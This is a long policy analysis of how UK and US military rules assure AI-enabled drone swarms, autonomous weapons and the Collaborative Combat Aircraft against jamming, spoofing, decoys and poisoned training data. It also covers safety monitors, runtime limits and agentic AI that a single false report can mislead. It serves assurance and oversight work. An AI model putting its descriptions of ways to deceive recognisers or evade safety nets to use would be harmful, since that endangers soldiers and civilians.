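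RA 1600 lists swarming and autonomous operation as optional features in every category, from drones under 250 grams to aircraft that carry people, so flying as a swarm does not in itself move a team into a higher category. By contrast, an armed drone below the Certified category needs a special clearance. The listed risk factors do not include the number of aircraft, but the list is open-ended and an MAA panel could count the number against an application.

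The MAA defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, excluding emergency procedures. Flying home after losing the link is an emergency procedure, so it would not make the eight aircraft's operation autonomous. If they are designed to keep watching the valley instead, the operation is autonomous, and the applicant needs procedures for whatever the pilot is not controlling. This is more permissive than NATO's code, which does not cover flight that the pilot cannot predict.

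### What the applicant must explain about links

For the Open category and S1, applicants work through a checklist in an annex to RA 1600. They describe the command link, how they monitor its integrity, and how the system reacts when the signal weakens. They explain what prevents radio interference, equipment faults or atmospheric conditions from breaking the link, and what the aircraft does in each phase of flight if the link fails. They also identify single points of failure across the system.

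The checklist does not name jamming or spoofing. Jamming fits under radio interference, so a careful applicant would cover it, but another might consider only accidental sources such as a nearby phone mast. Spoofing with a false satellite signal is easier to overlook. It can send the aircraft off course while the command link still works, so the lost-link routine never starts, and the question on navigation requires only a description of the equipment.

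The questions also suit one aircraft better than a team of eight. They cover the link to the operator but not the links between aircraft, including how one aircraft checks another's reports. A lost-link routine that protects a single aircraft can endanger a team. If a jammer cuts off all eight at once, and each climbs to the same height and flies to the same landing site, they could collide. The designers could space the aircraft 30 metres apart in height, but the team would then need a band of airspace 210 metres deep.

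A skilled applicant would notice these problems unprompted, but the MAA expects that organisations with little drone experience will often buy the aircraft in these lower categories. This makes the MAA's own panel very important, because it reviews each submission, normally within 60 working days, and can reject it or choose a different category.

In S2, the designers make a safety case instead of using the checklist. Their submission describes the intended operating environment and anything that raises or lowers the risk. They can address jamming fully there, but RA 1600 does not require them to state how well the aircraft team performs while jammed.

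Approval covers only the conditions in the MAA's letter, and an organisation that wants to go beyond them must apply again. Sixty working days is about twelve weeks, a long wait if an opponent has just introduced a new jammer and the fix involves new equipment. Units in the Open category and S1 can request a special clearance for a specific operational need.

### AI that affects how the aircraft fly

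The MAA's regulatory notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (MAA/RN/2025/04, 2025) gives guidance on AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The MAA says developers need enough evidence of the right kind for AI, as they do for any other method of building a system. It accepts that detailed requirements and their verification work differently for AI, which may create risks that are hard to quantify. The only solution it can prescribe so far is through the design of the surrounding system.

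The MAA therefore recommends that early applicants train a model by a suitable method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, and then keep it fixed for use within a defined operational design domain. Engineers can also use traditional techniques to build safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do, so that less depends on the AI. Fixing the model keeps it the same as the one the assessors examined, but it also means that an opponent who captures an aircraft can study the model still in use.

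There is no standard method of assurance. For a certified aircraft, the applicant raises a formal review item and seeks the MAA's agreement to the proposed approach. For other drones, the MAA advises an early discussion to agree an approach. Applicants may consider EASA's guidance, AMLAS and the unfinished ARP6983/ED-324, but none is compulsory.

In the notice, the MAA considers it infeasible to verify by test that an AI system, or complex conventional software, works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions. It says developers should expect some anomalous behaviour, limit its effects, and keep looking for evidence that the system is unsafe once it is in service. The MAA's position is realistic, because the eight aircraft could meet far more combinations of conditions than anyone could test. Developers must therefore choose a sample of conditions to test, but the notice has no advice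 on choosing hostile ones. It covers security only in a footnote that lists DO-326B and DO-356A among the existing frameworks.

The MAA also warns that adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour using real-time feedback, would bring significant challenges if they perform safety functions. That definition literally covers a team of aircraft that reassigns areas among its members as reports come in, even if every model on board is fixed. It would also cover an ordinary autopilot, so the MAA probably means systems that keep learning. It would help a swarm developer to clarify this with the MAA at the first meeting.

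Suggested remedies for adaptive drones outside the Certified category include "safety net" designs, manual overrides and kill switches. An override or kill switch that works by radio would fail during jamming, which is also when the eight aircraft would be acting most independently. An on-board safety net would still work, as long as it does not rely on the same false position as the software it monitors.

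The notice may not apply to the software that recognises vehicles if that software only sends reports to the operator, because it then doesn't influence the flight path. But if one aircraft circles each vehicle it finds while the others close the gap it leaves, the software does influence the flight, and an opponent can move the whole team with a dummy lorry.

### The ministry's AI directive

The MOD's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers the vehicle recogniser. It applies to object recognition in surveillance systems and to software that allocates tasks among crewed and uncrewed forces, and its overview of AI techniques includes swarming algorithms. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Five of the policy's paragraphs are directly relevant to the eight aircraft.

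| Paragraph | What the MOD requires or recommends | An application to the eight aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | For civilian robotic systems with AI, teams must identify the "military delta", the difference that military use makes to the operating conditions, and test for any drop in performance | Test a recogniser trained on ordinary traffic against camouflage and dummy vehicles |
| 139 | Engineers often lose the trace between requirements and learned software, so projects with major or higher risks need a recorded argument for choosing AI | Explain why a neural network should find the vehicles, when an operator could watch the video |
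| 193 | Risk analyses should cover the predictable behaviour of others in "both benign and adversarial environments" | Consider an opponent who switches on a jammer whenever the team approaches |
| 197 | Security analyses must cover misleading inputs and poisoned training data | Analyse painted patterns, and check who supplied the training images |
| 209 | Assurance must cover behaviour outside the design domain where the system may reasonably be expected to leave it, including because of an attack | Decide whether a jammed team flies home or continues |

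These requirements go further than the airworthiness rules. The MOD also requires developers to consider emergent effects and failures that cascade between connected systems (paragraph 82). This nearly describes how one spoofed aircraft can mislead its neighbours, although the MOD does not discuss a swarm member that deliberately sends false data.

Paragraph 209 requires careful thought about whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A system that fails safe stops its task without hurting anyone, while one that fails operational keeps working, perhaps less well. How much developers must prove depends on where they draw the boundary of the design domain. They must demonstrate that the AI meets its requirements and its users' needs inside the domain, including in realistic edge cases (paragraphs 169 and 170), but only that it behaves safely outside it (paragraph 171). Dstl's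 guide puts deliberately hostile inputs inside the domain, while the ministry treats attack as something that may push a system out of it.

Whether the project places jamming inside or outside the domain could decide whether the eight aircraft pass. A team that flies home when jammed has behaved safely and can pass if jamming is outside the domain, but has failed to do its job if jamming is inside. A narrow domain makes approval easier but the aircraft less useful. The directive does not prevent a project from choosing one, as long as the project states the limits and analyses what happens beyond them.

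The MOD does require developers to define performance targets for AI components and show that the components meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure (paragraph 76). But each project sets its own figures, and the requirement applies to components. The recogniser and the route planner could each meet their targets while the eight aircraft together leave half the valley unwatched. The MOD recommends but does not require a statement of how to measure acceptable performance in the operational environment (paragraph 148).

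The MOD also lets projects tailor the directive if they assess and manage the additional risk, recognising that some AI systems cannot comply with every requirement (paragraphs 17 and 18). In its cover note, the MOD described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It undertook to review the policy at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

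### Putting the directive into practice

JSP 936 gives each large defence organisation a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that suitable assurance is in place. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) confirms that every component organisation has nominated one. Projects rate their AI for ethical risk, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force merits special attention, so the eight aircraft would face closer scrutiny if the army connected their reports to a gun.

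In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Cockburn and Farrow report a structured review of the directive's requirements, which found eight areas of difficulty in applying them. These include judging whether evidence and arguments are adequate, managing evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance, but that applying it well will take better methods, more guidance and stronger organisations. They interpreted the requirements but did not take a system through the process, so their review shows where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do. For a swarm, the most serious difficulty is probably judging whether evidence is adequate, because the directive requires a project to analyse an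 attack but does not specify how many tests, or which ones, would be enough.

The ministry intended a second part of JSP 936 to provide guidance. *Supporting Resources*, an undated page from a discussion tool developed with Dstl, lists that part as unavailable to the public but notes that this may change. Unless that has changed, a company new to defence can read the obligations but not the official advice on meeting them.

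The Defence AI Centre, the MOD body that promotes and supports the use of AI, partly filled the gap in 2026 with its *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows an AI system through its life and treats assurance as a repeating cycle. Developers record their work on model, data and system cards, short structured summaries of what a component is for, what went into it and where it may fail. A card for the eight aircraft could record that nobody has tested the recogniser against dummy vehicles, but someone would still have to decide whether that omission is acceptable.

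Contracts are another weak point. JSP 936 requires users to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate" once it is in service. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the ministry has not yet turned this requirement into concrete contract terms, even though a model that tested well can fail six months later as adversaries adapt. If the contract for the eight aircraft does not specify who collects the data, how often, and who pays for retraining, the supplier has little reason to do either.

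### Who carries out the cyber assessment

The MAA's *Cyber security for airworthiness* sets out who is responsible for what under two further MAA regulations on electronic attack. Under RA 5890, the people responsible for the safety of an aircraft's design must assess its cyber risks and reduce any threat to air safety. They should also give operators instructions, including what to do during a security event. Under RA 1202, the people who own the operating risk must manage cyber threats throughout the aircraft's life, and should include the results in its safety case.

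The two regulations complement each other well because designers know how an attacker might get in, and commanders know where the aircraft will fly and who the attackers will be. The MAA also recognises that an attacker can introduce weaknesses through the supply chain, ground computers or mission equipment, so guarding the aircraft alone is not enough.

One problem for a swarm is that the MAA accepts DO-326A and DO-356A as the method of assessment. These standards exclude jamming, so British practice does too. The MAA does not forbid a wider assessment, so a buyer can ask for one.

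The other problem is that these rules do not make clear who must carry out the cyber assessment of the eight aircraft if they fly in S1. The MAA intends the regulations to cover every aircraft on the military register, but they assign their duties to type airworthiness authorities, aviation duty holders and a few equivalent posts. According to the MAA's list of required posts in RA 1600, the Open category and S1 have no type airworthiness authority and no duty holder. The S1 checklist covers software assurance but has no heading for cyber security. The separate regulation for S1 may assign the task.

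The MAA was also still rewriting the drone part of its main design standard, Defence Standard 00-970, when it introduced these regulations around 2023. In the meantime, it expected the certification basis for each drone that needed a type certificate to include cyber requirements. Almost no British drones hold a type certificate, so this expectation applies to very few of them.

### The case for flexible rules

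The MAA, Britain's military aviation regulator, chose not to treat small drones like fighter aircraft. In *Drone Regulations*, Royal Navy captain Dransfield explains that it deliberately moved away from the rules for crewed aircraft because an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to kill. The MAA's framework has to cover everything from hand-launched quadcopters to large aircraft that fly high for long periods, and it matches the regulatory burden to the risk. Dransfield's other reasons are that requiring full certification would ground most of Britain's 180 systems and that soldiers without drones also face danger.

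Allison reports a similar point from Mathieson, who said that the MAA has not yet had a case for which it could not find "a route to yes". This is encouraging for a developer with an unusual design, since the MAA will discuss a new form of evidence instead of rejecting it for lack of a standard. It is less reassuring about attack, because the routes that the MAA has found lead to acceptable risk to life, and a team can meet that standard by flying home every time it loses its link.

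There are also technical arguments against a fixed test. A jammer strong enough to challenge a quadcopter may be irrelevant to a jet, and opponents could learn from any published threshold how much power they need. The MOD considers the range of technologies too wide for it to be possible or appropriate to prescribe how every project should resolve the differences between AI and conventional software (paragraph 206). But it also states that AI must not be adopted where those differences create too much risk.

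*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in civil public services, found that UK and EU requirements there also expect testing and oversight but leave important decisions about which measures and thresholds to use to providers and public bodies. This is riskier in defence, because an opponent will look for weaknesses in whatever the provider decided not to measure.

The arguments for flexibility are good reasons not to impose one threshold on every drone, but they don't justify letting an applicant state no threshold at all. The MAA or the ministry could require each project to name the attacks it expects, choose a measure for the whole team and report the result, and could keep the figures secret. For the eight aircraft, a trial might jam the operator's link for 20 minutes and shift two of the calculated positions by 300 metres. The team would pass if it kept three quarters of the area under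 watch and attached a warning to any vehicle report that gave the wrong location. If it passed 59 independent trials in a row, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than one time in twenty against that attack. The result would be little guide to how the team would handle a different attack, but a commander would at least know which attack it had withstood.

Changes in 2026 put more emphasis on speed. The Civil Aviation Authority revised its guidance on drone risk assessment from 1 October, and *Navigating UK SORA* (sUAS News, 2026) describes the aim as clearer applications with less bureaucracy. The guidance is civil, but the MAA accepts the related international method, called SORA, for assessing risk to life from military drones. In the October budget, the government announced a drone regulation unit led by the MOD. *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m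 drone commitment* (Browning, 2026) describes the unit's task as reducing regulatory barriers and creating clearer routes for testing. Easier access to test ranges could produce much better evidence about jamming, if the unit allows trials with live interference.

The MAA will return to certification for larger aircraft. *The CCA Coronation Problem* (Cagliarini, 2026) reports that Britain has allocated £300 million to Storm Fighter, an uncrewed jet that would accompany a crewed fighter into contested airspace. The plan promised a demonstrator by 2030 and aimed to fly one beside a Typhoon as early as 2027. Mathieson expects that large uncrewed aircraft sharing airspace with civil traffic may have to meet the same standards as crewed ones, as the MQ-9B did. Those standards protect airliners that Storm Fighter might encounter on its way to combat. The MOD would need other evidence that the jet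 will still follow its pilot's directions when an opponent is jamming the link.

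## US policy and testing for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, but it excludes unarmed platforms however autonomous they are, so it does not cover the eight surveillance aircraft. If the army fitted each of them with a small warhead, the directive would apply, and the level of scrutiny would depend on who chooses the targets.

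### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and rank them and guide the weapon to them.

| Version of the eight aircraft | Class | Senior review |
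|---|---|---|
| Unarmed; they report vehicles to an operator | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed; an operator picks each vehicle they attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed; an operator marks an area and they attack any tank of a listed model there | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
| Armed; an operator supervises while they intercept drones in a mass attack on a staffed base | Autonomous, with operator supervision | No, because this kind of local defence is exempt |

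Under US policy, a weapon that searches for and attacks a listed model of tank is autonomous even if a person chose the area and the model, because a type of tank is too general to count as a target group selected by an operator. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target group. A weapon whose operator picks each vehicle does not need senior review, but an opponent could still mislead the operator with a dummy tank or a shifted position.

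The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so a programme cannot avoid this review by calling its aircraft experimental. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ too much from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

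The Pentagon declines to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these requirements.

### What the directive requires under attack

The U.S. Department of Defense requires verification, validation and realistic testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs senior review. The department wants enough confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must protect the weapon against tampering. Testers must repeat cyber tests as the design develops, analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon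 must watch for changes in the design or the environment that require further tests.

The directive's definition of failure covers cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain and degraded communications, as well as jamming, which the civil security standards exclude. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and the department does not accept never engaging as a way to achieve this. An armed team that flew home whenever it was jammed would therefore be safe but would not meet the mission requirement. The directive sets no figure for "acceptable" and no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, so each programme and its reviewers have to settle on their own. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on such thresholds.

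The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, covers lost communications in less detail than it once did. The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets that no operator had chosen if they lost their communications link. The 2023 edition dropped that rule and mentions degraded communications only as a cause of failure. Two general rules now partly replace it. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or get further input from the operator, and if the link is jammed, it can only break off.

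The limit on area is only as accurate as the aircraft's position estimate. If a spoofer makes an armed aircraft's receiver report a position 300 metres too far west, the aircraft could fly 300 metres past its eastern boundary and still calculate that it was within its area.

The directive has no specific rule for a hostile member of a swarm or team. Testers could count one as interference by "unauthorized parties", a phrase that recurs throughout the text. But a programme that tested only against jammed links and attempted break-ins could argue that it had covered such interference.

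### The overdue revision

In June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was due on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published it by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public version, although officials may be working from an unpublished one.

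The contents of a new edition are uncertain. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS discusses a broader approach that would treat the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring the eight unarmed aircraft under the directive, because their reports are part of the chain.

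### Who does the testing

The directive sets the aims of testing, but most of the methods are left to other documents. The department issued its general instruction on test and evaluation in November 2020. In 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office added a framework for test strategies and more detailed guidance on testing AI.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the office that checks the armed services' own testing. Congress created the office in 1983 so that people outside the purchasing programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Under the directive, DOT&E oversees the development of test standards, approves operational test plans for major programmes, and evaluates the weapons under its oversight, including how they perform against possible adversary action. Weapons outside its oversight must still undergo realistic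 tests, but the service that wants them judges the results. Cheap drones are more likely than a new fighter aircraft to fall outside DOT&E's oversight.

DOT&E has also lost many of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half the previous number, though staffing may have changed since then. An office of 46 people can review test plans, but it would struggle to provide specialists in jamming, machine learning and swarms for every programme it oversees.

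Cybersecurity authorisation is a separate decision, in which an authorizing official examines evidence on a system's computers, software and networks, including the results of attempts to break in, and then grants or refuses an authority to operate. Software programmes can seek a continuous authority, which lets them release updates under ongoing monitoring without a new decision each time. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires national security systems, which include the computers in weapons, to meet or exceed the cybersecurity requirements for other federal systems. An uncrewed aircraft team could meet all these requirements and still follow a false satellite signal.

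### One claim and its evidence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how separate examinations can miss a danger that none of them covers. Penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, so neither group notices that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. The paper proposes organising all the evidence around explicit claims. Five of its seven authors work in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

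The top-level claim for every system is that, while it operates within its defined scope, it will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers first prepare a plan for supporting this claim. They then establish assurance by building an assurance case, which is like a safety case but also covers whether the system does its job. They must maintain assurance once the system is in service. The system counts as assured only when its stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case.

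For the eight surveillance aircraft, the scope might include a spoofer that shifts two aircraft's calculated positions by 300 metres. The developers could then claim that commanders never receive a false vehicle location presented as reliable. The table divides that claim into three smaller claims, with invented test results.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A spoofed aircraft detects the shift by comparing its receiver with its camera and inertial sensors | Flights with live false signals | 95% |
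| A warning reaches the operator with each vehicle report from that aircraft | Software tests and radio trials | 99% |
| The operator notices the warning and does not pass the location on as reliable | Exercises with ordinary soldiers | 90% |

If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole claim holds in about 85 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85). About 15 in every 100 spoofed reports would still mislead a commander, even though each step succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. The operator is the weakest step, and neither an airworthiness assessment nor a cybersecurity authorisation would normally measure the operator's performance.

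Reviewers need to examine how the evidence supports each claim as closely as they examine the numbers. If the test flights used a sudden jump of 300 metres, they provide little evidence about a spoofer who builds up the same error over ten minutes. The developers would have to test slow drift too, exclude it from the scope, or ask someone to accept it as a remaining risk. If the camera software changed after fielding, they would have to re-examine the claim about detection, but not necessarily the one about operators.

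Kapusta and colleagues let developers choose their risk assessment methods and leave templates and worked examples to later work. They define risk by severity and probability, but the probability of an attack is hard to estimate because the opponent decides when to attack. They also call for rigorous red-teaming, in which testers play the opponent, and this gives developers a better basis for assessing risk than a guessed attack rate.

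### Controls outside the main guidance

A programme office also needs to know that it is expected to provide such evidence. The department buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway. Programmes on this pathway first write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support, then build and deliver the software in short cycles.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced two hypothetical programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, through the planning phase. For each document or decision required, it assessed whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. Guidance consistently covered modular development and general cybersecurity, but was weak or missing on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain them, and handling a decline in their performance.

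Some of the missing instructions exist in supplementary documents. Lugo and Davis list twenty documents that a programme may have to consult, and the two most directly about testing AI are among the supplements. Programme offices therefore have to interpret them on their own, and do so inconsistently. An office buying the eight aircraft would know that it must write a test strategy, but the main instruction would not require it to specify how far the vehicle recogniser's accuracy may fall after an opponent changes camouflage before the recogniser must be retrained. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the pathway and changes to the documents that offices already have to produce.

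Their scenarios show situations the guidance does not cover, but real offices may do better or worse than it requires. An October 2026 report by Congress's audit office gives some evidence from actual projects. Officials told the auditors that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Defense Department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included target recognition and a system to counter camouflage, both areas where an opponent has good reason to deceive the software.

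### Testing AI agents in the command post

The eight aircraft's reports may also go to agentic AI, software that acts much more freely than the aircraft do. It pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing its own sources and tools and often keeping a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

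Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them:

- Testers can set bounds on what the system may do, specify its inputs, and know which other systems it will connect to.
- The system behaves repeatably, evidence about it stays valid, and its objectives do not shift.
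- Evidence about the parts supports conclusions about the assembled system.
- A human operator can supervise it effectively.

Agentic AI weakens all eight. Suppose a command-post agent receives an order to locate a convoy. It may consult a commercial satellite service that nobody connected during testing. If it stores the information it gathers, then within days it is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated the software. An opponent could exploit this by sending one false vehicle report through a spoofed aircraft. The agent might then use that report in its advice for days.

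Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the agent will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90 per cent of the time and a fifty-step task about 61 per cent of the time. Testing it only on single answers would make it look much more reliable.

Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about such a system's behaviour lack support, but narrower ones may be possible as methods mature. A developer might show that an agent stays within a bounded mission, that software blocks certain actions at runtime, and that results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. Some evidence can come only from service, so they want the decision to field a system to stay under review after deployment, with expiry dates for evidence and named people responsible for the remaining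 uncertainty.

The study reviews documented practice and draws on expert interviews, so it identifies weak reasoning but does not measure how often fielded agents fail. It excludes conventional machine learning, and its findings apply more directly to the command post than to the recogniser on each aircraft. It also does not assess methods for proving that human supervision works, which is an important omission for American policy because Directive 3000.09 relies on commanders and operators exercising "appropriate levels of human judgment".

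### New organisations for uncrewed systems

Responsibility for uncrewed systems began to shift in 2026. In a memo reported on 1 July, Hegseth created a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, whose title specifies direct reporting (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command will have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some of what the Army, Navy and Air Force do for themselves, such as buying equipment. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

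The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo setting out its timetable and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team building the command is to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation in law, but the memo provides for the defense secretary to delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

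These changes matter for assurance because Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to particular posts. It makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. The directive would apply to the new command but does not list it among those with these duties. If the command used delegated powers to buy an armed version of the eight aircraft, the department would need to specify who tests the weapon, who submits it for approval and who watches for new forms of attack. The overdue revision is an obvious place to do that.

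### Speed and independent testing

Hegseth justified the new command by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November he issued guidance on counter-drone weapons, which Vincent (2026) described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* as an attempt to reform historically lengthy approvals. Soldiers without a working defence against drones can be killed while officials are still examining one, and test results lose value as the opponent develops new jammers.

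Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, warned Hegseth in a June letter that an opponent might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause friendly fire or kill civilians in an allied country (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The ally might then withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An opponent could choose the incident that does the most political damage. Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation.

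Neither side can show from public evidence how much time Directive 3000.09 adds, because the department does not discuss individual reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's 2023 edition made the review process easier to follow by adding a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes. Unclear requirements may cause more delay than strict ones. Kapusta and colleagues blame uncertainty about testing and acquisition for much of the slow adoption of AI, and expect clear, consistent requirements to speed it up.

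Independent testing is most valuable against manipulation because a programme under pressure to deliver has little incentive to look for attacks its aircraft can't withstand. Early use in combat produces realistic data, but an opponent who has found a weakness may wait to exploit it until it matters more. The trials themselves need not take long; the 59 in the British example would take 15 days at four a day. If a programme waits six months for that evidence, most of the delay probably comes from arranging a range where live jamming is allowed, or from waiting for signatures. The department could shorten those waits without cutting the trials.

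## The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is weighing speed against evidence as it buys much larger aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will carry missiles and fly with crewed fighters, whose pilots will direct them. The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software under separate contracts so that it can replace the software without proving again that the aircraft fly safely. That arrangement limits the damage faulty software can do, but it protects much less against an opponent who deceives software that works as designed.

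### The programme in December 2026

Two types are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. The names became official in September, according to Stassis (2026) in *Vengeance and Fury*. Prototypes carry the prefix Y, as in YFQ-42A. The production decision came in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. At that point the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. By September the target was at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

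The aircraft's price is classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports only that each costs less than about $30 million, a third the price of an F-35. The contracts cover the first three production lots, and the Air Force has not disclosed how it will divide them between the two makers.

Six firms may sell the Air Force mission software over the next six years. The Air Force is funding three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to compete in two six-month phases, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It committed to building the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose the software that will direct most of them.

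A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a joint review with the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the aircraft's new autopilot, designed for a fighter's hard turns, had made about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, he said. Even 43 flights without a crash would have given 95 per cent confidence only that the new autopilot's crash rate was below about one in fifteen flights.

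### Two layers of software

The faulty autopilot is part of the flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and controls basic flight. Mission autonomy is a separate program that determines where the aircraft goes and what it does there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes it as an "AI pilot" that turns basic directions from a human operator into specific manoeuvres for the flight software to carry out.

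The two layers meet at a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) describes it as a universal standard for mission autonomy, intended to prevent any one supplier from locking the Air Force in. If one company owned the interface, rivals could connect their software only on that company's terms.

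A fighter pilot might tell a CCA to search an area 40 kilometres ahead. The mission autonomy plans a route, points the sensors and, when it detects something, commands a sharp turn towards it. The flight software checks that command against the aircraft's limits. If the turn would put 9 g on the airframe and the limit at that speed is 6 g, the aircraft turns at 6 g. Alexander described this kind of protection on the YFQ-42A, where the autopilot puts limits on commands and scales them with speed.

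This design lets engineers rely less on the mission autonomy, but they must rely more on the flight software. The April crash originated in the flight software, which is supposed to limit the effects of the mission autonomy's mistakes. Weight and balance also change as an aircraft burns fuel and releases weapons, so a new missile may require fresh tests of the flight software even if the mission autonomy has not changed.

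### Retesting after a change

The Air Force does not appear to have published its procedure for clearing new mission software. The architecture suggests roughly the following sequence for an update that changes how several CCAs divide targets among themselves:

1. Engineers confirm that the airframe, computers and flight software are unchanged. The earlier evidence on handling, structural loads and engine behaviour then still applies.
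2. They check that the new software complies with A-GRA, including the content, units and timing of every message. The Air Force requires continuous compliance from all six suppliers.
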